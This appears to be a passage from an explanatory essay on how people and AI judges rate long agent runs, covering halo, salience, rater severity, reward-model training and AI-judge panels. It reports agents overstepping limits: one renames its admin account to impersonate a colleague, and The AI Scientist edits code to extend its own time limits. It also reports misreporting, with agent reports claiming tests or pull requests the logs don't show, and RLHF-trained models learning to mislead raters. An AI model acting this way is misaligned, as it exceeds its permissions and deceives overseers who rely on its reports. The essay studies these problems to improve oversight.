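The third study had better controls. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the requirements and assumptions below the record and linked each one to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had apparently met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and which tasks appeared with which interface, and asked people to spend about five minutes on each task.

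Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the standard interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much. The published percentages and average confidence scores also make it possible to work out how many mistakes of each kind people made:

| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
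| Average time when identifying a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People accepted the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the standard one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people would otherwise have rejected. People identified wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few cases the effect could plausibly be zero.

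The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure. A developer who sends low-confidence verdicts to a second reviewer would therefore catch fewer mistakes. The increase in confidence on wrong answers is based on 11 verdicts in each condition, and its 95% confidence interval barely excludes zero.

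Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces that would appear when people have less time or motivation. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. This may be a form of halo effect, if finding that the sums were right made them trust the rest. They could also have just lacked the time to check more.

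### Halo or a sensible inference

Trusting an answer because the process looks reasonable isn't necessarily a mistake, since the process gives raters useful information. In the second study, participants also used it to find errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewer it relied on had a child, as the question required.

A reasonable-looking process is weaker evidence of a right answer when wrong runs often look reasonable too. Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers. If it also looks reasonable in 30% of the runs with wrong answers, then a reasonable-looking process raises the chance of a right answer to 83%. If it looks reasonable in 80% of them, the chance rises only to 64%. A rater who trusts the process as much in the second case as in the first is making a bad inference about an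 answer they haven't checked, but this isn't quite halo in the strong sense.

The studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues can't show which of these happened. Participants judged whether the answer was correct but didn't score the process separately, so we can't tell whether those with a higher opinion of the process were also more likely to accept the answer. The participants' explanations are weak evidence too, because some people may have accepted the answer first and found the process reasonable afterwards, like the students who blamed the instructor's accent.

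The third study is further complicated because the researchers based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so an unmet requirement got a green tick if that reasoning treated it as met. People who trusted the ticks may have been following what looked like a verdict, as people do with an AI judge, without forming any general impression of the agent.

An experiment modelled on Nisbett and Wilson's could separate halo from inference. Researchers could make two versions of the Florida trip record, one in which the agents keep orderly notes on restaurants and activities and one in which those notes are messy. The lodging prices, the budget and the final plan would be the same in both. Raters would say whether the plan is within budget and, separately, how orderly the notes are. Half of the raters for each version would look through the record unaided. The researchers would show the other half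 the lodging step, explain that the prices are per night and give them the correct total.

If raters are only making an inference, orderly notes should matter when they haven't found the lodging error and stop mattering once they know the correct total. If they are making a strong halo error, the notes should still influence them. With invented numbers, the percentage of raters who accept the plan as within budget might look like this:

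| | Orderly notes | Messy notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters, under either explanation | 70% | 50% |
| Raters shown the correct total, if inference | 5% | 5% |
| Raters shown the correct total, if strong halo | 20% | 5% |

A budget is so clear-cut that almost all raters may reject the plan once they know the total, which would hide a real halo effect. Researchers should repeat the test with a quality that is more open to judgement, such as whether the agents took enough care over lodging. They should also show a separate group only the lodging steps and the final plan from each version, as a check like the silent videotape. This group should rate the versions the same. Including matching runs with a correct budget would show whether orderly notes make raters worse at telling good plans from bad ones or only more willing to accept any plan.

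The two explanations call for different remedies. Raters who infer too much from a tidy process could learn from feedback how often this agent's tidy runs turn out wrong. Such feedback would help less with raters who still favour a tidy agent after seeing the evidence against it. For them, a developer could have one person judge the result and another the process. Eckes and Jin cite evidence from Lai and colleagues that ratings may contain less illusory halo when each rater scores only one quality. This costs more. It also doesn't always work, because raters scoring different qualities can still be impressed by the same feature of the run.

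## Conspicuous events, quiet faults and the agent's own account

Raters make a salience error when part of a run sways them too much simply because it stands out. Events tend to stand out when they are unusual, vivid, negative or often repeated. In an agent's log, such events could include a rare warning, a long error message, an apology or fifty identical retries.

Salience, unlike recency, doesn't depend on an event's position. A crash at step 10 of 150 can dominate a rating if it is dramatic enough. The peak-end rule combines the two effects, since the peak is salient and the end is recent. A rater who gives an agent a low reliability score because of one dramatic crash, which the agent repaired, makes a salience error. If the crash also lowers the rater's score for the agent's writing, the rater makes a halo error as well.

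### Attention, weight and blame

In *Attention and weight in person perception*, Fiske (1980) had students look at photographs of people's behaviour and rate how likeable each person was. The students changed the slides themselves, so Fiske could record how long they looked. They looked longer at negative and extreme behaviour, and also gave it more weight in their ratings.

This may be reasonable, because extreme behaviour often reveals more about a person than ordinary behaviour does. A similar result in performance appraisal is harder to justify. In *Further Evidence on the Negativity Bias in Performance Evaluation*, two managers had equivalent results overall, but one had some outcomes above target and some below, while the other's were all above. Participants judged the manager with mixed results more harshly, whether they played the supervisor or one of the managers.

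*Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* reports a 2002 experiment in which Lassiter, Geers and colleagues changed only what was conspicuous. They filmed a re-enacted confession with two cameras at once, one pointed at the suspect and the other showing the suspect and the detective equally. Each of 205 people then watched a three-hour reconstruction of a manslaughter trial that included one of the two recordings. When the camera pointed at the suspect, 31% voted guilty, compared with 15% when it showed both men.

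The judge warned some participants not to let the camera angle influence them. When the published results for the separate groups are combined, 24% and 11% of people who heard this warning voted guilty, compared with 36% and 17% of everyone else. The warning may have helped a little, but the groups were too small to tell. Moving the camera had a clearer effect in a second experiment with 42 adults, where pointing it at the detective instead of showing both men cut convictions by 35 percentage points.

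According to *Illusory causation* (2002), people attribute too much causal influence to whatever is salient, and four studies support the idea that this bias begins when they first perceive an event. If so, rereading a log may not help raters much when they look for a root-cause step, because the same event will stand out again.

### A repaired crash and a silent assumption

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports observations of a biology laboratory that tests agents on videos of fruit flies. In one task, an agent has to label video frames by whether a walking fly's leg is on the ground or swinging. The data may pass between MATLAB, which counts from one, and Python, which counts from zero. An agent that overlooks this difference can shift every label by a frame, although the code still runs and the graphs still look plausible.

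Suppose an agent makes this mistake in a run with a 2,000-line log. Earlier in the run, its script crashed because a software library was missing. The error messages and three attempts to fix the problem fill 240 lines.

| | Crash | Frame shift |
|---|---|---|
| Length in the log | 240 lines | 1 line |
| Warning | Several error messages | None |
| Agent's response | Installs the library and reruns the script | None |
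| Effect on the final labels | None | Every label is one frame out |

A rater who looks at ten lines at random has a 72% chance of seeing part of the crash and a 0.5% chance of seeing the line that shifts the frames. Even a rater who does not overweight vivid events is therefore far more likely to know about the crash than about the shift. Salience error makes this worse, because the rater may also give the crash too much weight.

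Errors that are easy to see are often harmless because the message that alerts the rater also alerts the agent. If half of 100 errors produce an error message, and the agent repairs 90% of those and 20% of the others, 5 errors with a message and 40 without one remain. A rater who investigates every error message but nothing else will find at most 5 of the 45 remaining errors.

The laboratory also encountered a real silent fault. An agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had got its answer.

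Repetition can hide a fault in a similar way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The waiting fills most of the record, but the agent had already asked the wrong person and renamed the account without permission. It also never changed the name back.

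Some crashes matter, and sometimes the fault lies in how the agent repairs them. Passi and Singh describe how The AI Scientist, an automated research system, hit time limits on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limits when it should have made the experiments faster. A rater who sees only that the timeout errors stopped might count this as a successful repair.

### What annotators and agents overlook

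Researchers don't appear to have tested whether conspicuous errors distort people's ratings of agent runs. The nearest human evidence comes from *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which collected three months of activity from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, with an average of 8,143 actions each. Three annotators used parts of these histories to predict what a user would do next, such as whether they would like a video.

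Chen and colleagues examined some of the wrong predictions and discussed them with the annotators. They concluded that, under a heavy mental load, the annotators relied on striking or frequent patterns and missed rarer but more informative ones. For example, a user might watch many food videos but always skip restaurant reviews. An annotator who noticed only the general interest in food would wrongly expect the user to like a restaurant review.

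A rater could make the same mistake with an agent that checks its figures nineteen times but skips the twentieth check, the one that mattered. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred, and they had no comparison group working under a lighter load. Predicting what a person will do also differs from judging what an agent has done.

The study by Wang and colleagues provides more evidence about agents than about human readers. An AI annotator read 95 failed runs in full. In 68 of them (72%), it found evidence against the error that appeared before the failure became visible. In 60 of those 68, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

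This suggests that a patient reader could often find the contradiction in the log, but it doesn't measure how often people do. The 72% could be too high, because the annotator knew that every run had failed and was looking for an explanation. Wang and colleagues give no figures for agreement with human annotators on this question.

For 88 of the runs, the study compares the step where the AI annotator said the error began with the step people had already labelled. The two matched in 40 runs. In 37, the AI annotator chose an earlier step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption and the agent merely acted on it at the step people had labelled. These differences aren't necessarily human mistakes, since the people were looking for the decisive step and the AI annotator for the earliest one.

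In most of the other 11 runs, the step that people had labelled was a real error, but the agents later repaired it, and a different fault that nobody corrected led to the failure. This would fit salience error if the repaired errors were more conspicuous than the uncorrected faults, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how conspicuous they were.

The same collection includes evidence that conspicuous events do not strongly attract blame. In 25 runs, a content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Raters blamed the agent in charge in only 4 of these runs, even though the error was conspicuous and came right at the end. They may have judged, perhaps correctly, that another agent had already made the decisive mistake.

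Researchers could test for salience error directly by showing half of the raters a repaired crash with its full error message and the other half the same crash with the message cut to one line. This changes nothing about what the error caused, unlike moving the error to another place in the run. Lower ratings from the raters who saw the full message would be evidence of salience error. Researchers could also put a silent fault elsewhere in the run and check whether the full message makes raters less likely to find it.

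### The agent's own report

The agent also influences what stands out, because it usually finishes with a short report in plain language. A busy rater may read only this part of the record in full. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs, using a collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents.

On average, agents referred to 9.4% of their actions in their reports, but this low figure partly reflects how Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted. They matched each claim to at most one action, so a claim to have edited ten files would count as a reference to one edit. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, which could cover at most 7% of those actions. The low average therefore doesn't show that agents left out what mattered.

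A second measure avoids this problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave an AI model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. The model scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the kinds of action and the number of each match the log perfectly. Readers evidently can't rely on the report to learn how the agent worked.

They also tested whether the report resembled the agent's plan more than its actions. Their index is:

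share of the report's actions found, in order, in the plan − share found, in order, in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both of the reported actions are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The median index was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index was higher in sessions where the agent had departed further from its plan (correlation .55). This could mean that agents tend to describe the work they intended to do, but both measures depend on the same log. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, which could produce some of this correlation even if the plan had no influence on the report.

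Individual cases are easier to interpret. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only reading and searching. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposed code change), but its log contained no command to do so. Such claims can mislead a rater who is short of time, because they seem to answer the rater's main question.

An AI judge often accepted agents' unsupported claims. A human coder checked a sample of 99 claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log and found no supporting action for 63. The AI judge accepted 37 of those 63. The sample came from the harder cases, so it doesn't show how often agents make unsupported claims in general.

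#### Comparison with employees

Appraisal researchers study a similar problem called impression management, which is what people do to influence how others see them. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017), a meta-analysis of 18 articles covering 8,635 people, found that self-promotion and similar tactics were more effective in job interviews than in ratings of job performance. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues, in which impression management correlated at .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with performance ratings.

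Peck and Levashina suggest that self-promotion is less convincing to supervisors because they have seen the employee's work over time. An interviewer has much less evidence to check a candidate's claims against. By analogy, a rater who reads only the agent's report is in the interviewer's position, and also reading the log brings the rater closer to the supervisor's. But these correlations don't show how much the tactics distort ratings, since capable people may also be better at presenting themselves.

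An agent's report can have this effect even if the agent doesn't intend to impress anyone, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim that agents intend to. An agent that writes a false "all tests pass" out of habit misleads a trusting rater as much as one that does so deliberately. Unlike with employees, a rater can check most claims about an agent's actions against the log straight away. Claims about what an agent refrained from doing can take longer to check, because the rater may have to search the whole run. Only about 5% of the claims in the coding reports were of this kind, so a rater will rarely learn from the report what the agent left out.

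### When striking events are a good guide

Looking at striking events first can be a sensible way to use limited time. The annotators in the study by Chen and colleagues relied on striking and frequent patterns, yet they predicted whether users would respond to videos, for example by liking them, much better than chance. They scored 50 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed responses and false predictions. Random guessing at the true rate would have scored about 9, and predicting a response every time about 16.

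The same reasoning can apply to agent runs. Suppose a log has 10 error messages and 100 quiet steps, and a rater needs one minute to check each. Each error message has a 10% chance of leading to an unrepaired fault, and each quiet step has a 2% chance of containing one. A rater with ten minutes does better to start with the error messages, because they will find one fault on average by checking all ten, but only 0.2 by checking ten quiet steps at random.

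Error messages are a bad place to stop checking, because on average the quiet steps still contain two of the three faults. A rater who finds nothing wrong in the error messages has learned fairly little about the rest of the run and shouldn't assume it is free of faults.

Starting with the error messages also becomes less useful as agents get better at repairing errors. If the chance that a message leads to an unrepaired fault falls from 10% to 1%, the rater would do better to check quiet steps at random. Passi and Singh make the related point that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent.

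Efficiency can justify where a rater looks first, but it doesn't justify giving a striking event more weight once the rater understands it. If the rater has confirmed that the agent repaired a crash properly and lost only a few minutes, the crash should barely affect a rating of the result, however many lines of the trajectory it fills.

Raters can also improve on choosing quiet steps at random by targeting likely trouble spots, such as steps where the agent picks a unit, chooses a sample or replaces a method it was told to use. Software could make some quiet faults conspicuous, much as Lassiter and colleagues changed verdicts by moving the camera. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results when the log contains no action that could have verified them, which would flag "all tests pass" if the agent ran no tests.

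In the fly laboratory, a researcher uses a graph for this purpose. The left and right legs of a walking fly alternate, so their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, the researcher can see at a glance that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The graph wouldn't reveal the shifted labels, though, because the legs would still alternate.

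## Which errors averaging removes, and which a trained agent learns

A developer can have several people rate each run and average their scores. This reduces errors that differ from rater to rater, such as one person's severity or misreading of a log, but not errors that all the raters make in the same direction. If every rater misses the same subtle fault, the average score won't reflect it.

Suppose each rater's score for a run is wrong by a shared amount b, plus an individual amount that averages zero, has a standard deviation of s and is independent of the other raters' errors. The individual amounts partly cancel when n raters' scores are averaged, so the expected squared error is

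b² + s²/n

With b = 0.4 and s = 0.8 on a seven-point scale, the typical error (the square root of this) falls as follows:

| Raters | Shared part, b² | Individual part, s²/n | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |

The first three extra raters reduce the typical error by 0.32, and the next twelve by only 0.12. The ratings alone are not enough to decide when to stop adding raters, because disagreement between raters is evidence only about s, not b, and sixteen raters who agree closely could all be wrong by 0.4 or by 2.

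A shared error that is the same for every run, like Rater A's severity described earlier, cancels out when a developer compares runs. A shared error does more harm when it varies from run to run, for example by raising the scores of tidy runs and lowering those of runs with a dramatic crash.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the error in ratings of agent runs is shared among raters. The experiments on order found primacy about as often as recency, so the two might partly cancel in a mixed group of raters, but not if something pushes all the raters the same way, such as an interface that opens at the final answer. Halo looks more likely to be shared, since assertive wording misled crowdworkers in a consistent direction.

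### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Individual raters' errors are large in ordinary workplaces. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues reanalysed supervisors' ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 managers at other firms. More than 49% of the variance in ratings was related to who did the rating, and only 1% to 11% came from the qualities on the form, such as teamwork or communication.

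In the manufacturing sample, supervisors' general severity or leniency accounted for 17% to 22% of the variance, depending on how the researchers combined the scores. A further 26% to 34% came from individual supervisors' views of particular managers. A developer can subtract a rater's general severity, but needs a second rater when the first is harsh on one run and generous on the next.

Researchers disagree about whether all this variance is error. The usual estimate of the reliability of one supervisor's rating, .52, comes from a 1996 meta-analysis that treats every difference between supervisors as error. Murphy and DeShon objected in 2000 that two supervisors may see different parts of a person's work. If one knows how a manager treats clients and the other knows how the same manager runs a warehouse, their ratings could differ and both be right.

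To estimate how much this could matter, Jackson and colleagues borrowed a figure from assessment centres, where candidates do several exercises and researchers can separate differences between exercises from differences between raters. They treated up to 38% of the systematic rater variance as meaningful. On that assumption, reliability in the manufacturing sample would rise from 0.50 to 0.69 (0.50 + 0.38 × 0.50). This is a projection from a different setting, and 0.69 is below the usual standard for such measures.

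Murphy and DeShon's objection seems weaker for agent runs, because every rater can read the same record. A provisional estimate of reliability is about .80 in some occupations where pairs of raters watch the same person at the same time. But raters who skim a long log may read different parts of it, and a failed run can have several real faults, so some disagreement about agents is probably informative too.

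### Correcting for severe raters

When raters' severity differs, a run's average score depends partly on who happened to rate it. Educational testers have long corrected for this with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together. For two neighbouring scores on a scale, such as 5 and 6, it assumes that

log(chance of a 6 / chance of a 5) = quality of the work − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for a 6

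- Quality is what the developer wants to know. A better run makes the higher score more likely.
- Difficulty allows for criteria on which high scores are rare. "No unnecessary actions" may be harder to satisfy than "polite to the customer".
- Severity lowers all of a rater's scores. A lenient rater has a negative value.
- The threshold is how hard it is to get from a 5 to a 6 in particular. In some versions each rater has their own thresholds, which allows for people who avoid the ends of the scale.

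Suppose a run has a quality of 1.5, and the difficulty and the threshold are both 0.5. If a rater of average severity (0) gives either a 5 or a 6, the chance that it is a 6 is 62%. For a rater with a severity of 1 it is 38%, and for one with a severity of −1 it is 82%. Fitting the model to many such scores finds the values that best explain them. If Ana scores lower than Ben on most of the runs they both rated, the model estimates a higher severity for Ana than for Ben. This requires overlap, because if Ana and Ben rated separate batches and no other raters link them, there is no way to tell whether lower scores come from a harsher rater or a worse batch.

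*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to news-summary ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient compared with the others, and three were fairly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

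In the raw averages, the model T5 ranked above the other AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback came first, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Adjusting for raters explains only part of this change, because a simpler statistical model with no rater terms had already moved one of the two up to second place among the AI models.

It isn't clear that the new ranking is better, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had no trusted scores to check it against. They call the work a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a version covering all the sources together. Unless something ties the separate scales together, the same quality value may mean different things for two sources. They also report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. Constant severity would then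 lower every source by about the same amount and should barely change the ranking, so raters may have been harsher on some sources than on others.

#### What the correction can't see

The model measures severity relative to the other raters. If all of them score a point too low, it finds nobody severe.

A shared recency error is undetectable for the same reason. Suppose every rater judges any run with a late mistake to be 0.5 worse than it is, whether or not the mistake did harm. The scores are the same as if those runs really were 0.5 worse, so the model estimates them as worse. An extra term could let raters differ in how strongly they react to late mistakes, but it would still measure only those differences.

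A shared halo error can make the statistical model look more suitable. The version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used assumes that all four scores reflect one underlying quality. They checked this assumption and found that the scores were closely correlated, with an average internal consistency of .85 out of a maximum of 1. That could be true halo, but a shared halo error would produce the same result.

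### How a shared error gets into training

The effects of a shared error last longer when developers train an agent on the ratings. They usually start by fitting a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of runs. In the classic form, the model gives each step a score and adds the scores up. The predicted chance that a rater prefers run 1 is

1 / (1 + e^−(total for run 1 − total for run 2))

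If two trajectories have equal total scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose the first. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the model's scoring to raise the predicted chance of the choices raters actually made. The agent then practises, and further training makes the behaviour that the model scores highly more common.

In this example, run 1 is good until a weak last step, and run 2 is mediocre until an excellent one:

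| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Plain total | Total if step 4 counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Run 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Raters who weigh the steps equally prefer run 1 with probability 0.62. If they all count the last step three times, that probability falls to 0.29.

Adding raters makes the result worse when they all overweight the last step. Run 1 wins 29% of the time with one such rater, 20% when three vote, and 9% when nine vote. If the raters instead weight the steps equally, run 1 wins 62% of the time with one rater and 68% when three vote. Collecting more comparisons from raters who overweight the last step similarly makes the reward model reproduce the wrong preference more precisely.

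An agent trained on such a reward model has an incentive to focus on its endings. Under the triple weighting, improving the last step by 0.1 adds as much reward as improving all three earlier steps by 0.1 each. A reward model that adds up steps equally can't represent the triple weight directly, but it can come close by overvaluing features common in last steps, such as a confident closing report. Reward models for language models often give a whole response one score, and these could learn the end-weighting directly.

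This argument rests on arithmetic, and no experiment seems to have traced a recency error from people's ratings of long agent runs into an agent's behaviour. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) points out that adding up steps equally assumes people judge that way too, and that the peak-end rule suggests they may not. In its experiments, people compared two runs shown side by side as short looping videos, with no time limit, so they could watch every part again. Replaying a video is easy when it lasts a few seconds, but few raters will read a 150-step log three times.

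### When it is reasonable to look at the end

People who give weight to the end of a run may have a good reason. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people a simple game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Most moves cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. The researchers then showed participants pairs of short segments of play and asked which they preferred. After removing participants who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

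The sum of rewards within a segment didn't fully explain the choices. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that had improved the van's position more. Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible play:

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the segment + value of the final position)

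The value of a position is the most the van could still earn from there. Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination and each move costs $1, so its position is worth $40. Three moves towards the destination cost $3 and lead to a position worth $43, so the regret is zero. Three moves away also cost $3 but lead to a position worth $37, so the regret is $6. The rewards sum to −$3 in both cases, so a reward model based on the sum would treat the two segments as equally good, although people can see that the first is better.

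Regret predicted the choices better than the sum did, with an average prediction error of 0.57 compared with 0.62 (guessing scores 0.69). So people who seem to overweight the end may instead be judging what is likely to happen next.

This defence works better for segments than for finished runs, because no future rewards remain once a run is over. Knox and colleagues note that regret and the sum of rewards predict the same preferences when two segments start in the same state, involve no chance and both end the task. The last step of a finished agent run may still deserve a high score for producing the result, but a rater who then triples that score counts the result more than once, since the score should already include it.

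### Learning from what raters believe

Researchers have also tried to reinterpret mistaken feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a well-known case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, and people approved. If a developer knows what people believed they saw, the approval still shows that people value grasping, and the developer can then reward the agent for actually grasping the ball.

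In this theory, a rater's score is a sum over features of the run, where each feature's value to the rater is multiplied by how strongly the rater believes it is present. Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed when it ran none, and a rater believes the report and gives the run a 1. A reward model trained on this run, which contains the claim but no tests, will assign the 1 to the claim. A model that is also given the rater's beliefs could instead assign the 1 to running tests.

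It could do so only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If this rater believes that tests passed when, and only when, the agent claims they did, the developer can learn only the combined value of the claim and the passing tests from the scores. The developer would also need scores for runs where the rater believes that only one of the two occurred, such as a run where the log shows the test results but the agent makes no claim about them. Lang and Forré work out when beliefs vary enough for this, and suggest using AI models to approximate them. Their work is theoretical, and for a 150-step log the difficult part would be finding out what the rater believed.

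### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

An agent that learns to please raters might become better at hiding its mistakes from them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on shorter outputs. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training just described, to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

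Training the models raised people's approval of their output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On the reading task, with one of the two reward models, people approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

The programming experiment shows how a model could learn to exploit a habit that reviewers share. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write less readable programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Averaging the ratings of sixteen reviewers would have helped little if they all used simple tests.

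However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. Their ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by sounding correct.

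Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading setups with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate. That undermines the reading result as evidence about normal training. They didn't repeat the human judging or rerun the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had been cut. They don't dispute the general risk.

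When the model in their study could earn reward by being right, it mostly did. This suggests that the risk is greatest on tasks where the agent often can't succeed, or where raters can't tell whether it has. Raters may often be unable to tell on long agent runs.

### AI judges as replacements

Developers who find human ratings noisy and expensive can use AI judges instead. An AI judge doesn't get bored or want to be liked, but it can still rate too leniently or too severely. The evidence here comes from ratings of people, essays and short responses, not from agent runs.

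In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. On a five-point scale, it gave about 60% of them the middle rating. When told to place each one in the correct fifth of the group, it put only 0.2% in the bottom fifth, where 20% belonged. Human managers also tend to avoid low ratings, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this from human writing.

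The leniency largely disappeared when the judge had a clear standard. In another test, workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, and the rater saw how many they got right on one page out of ten. Human raters scored workers about 10 points higher out of 100 when they knew the rating determined a bonus. The AI judge's scores didn't change, and they were closer to the workers' true results than the human raters' scores were, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one.

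Averaging would probably have narrowed this gap, because the human raters differed widely from one another but used the information sensibly on average. It would not have removed their generosity about bonuses, because they shared that error.

#### Severity and halo

AI judges can also be far too severe. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 correlated with the human scores about equally well, at .47 to .56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation wouldn't have noticed the difference in severity. On a set of English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

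Asking the same judge several times made its scores more consistent but not much more accurate. Repetition reduces the random part of a judge's error but not its bias. Switching to a newer version of the judge can change that bias. When the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average score on the same essays fell by 133 points. A developer who switched judges halfway through a project could mistake such a drop for a decline in the agent's performance.

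Human scores for a sample of the work can correct much of the severity. Sunkavalli used 100 essays to estimate each judge's average offset from the human scores, then subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge had wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. The correction reduced this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got about a quarter of the essays wrong. Unlike the Rasch model, this method can correct a severity that all the judges share, because it compares them with human scores. It also copies any error in those scores.

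It is less clear how AI judges compare with people on halo, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that AI judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but the two groups had rated different essays on different criteria. When both rated the same essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Among the cheaper models, asking for each quality's rating in a separate call roughly halved the halo measure, and separate calls are easier to arrange than a different person for each quality.

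#### Panels of AI judges

Using several different judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, then for the purpose of averaging they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses and found a correlation of .21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five. The invented raters at the start of this section have almost the same correlation, .20, if their shared error varies from run to run.

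Stronger judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | .20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | .56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | .19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

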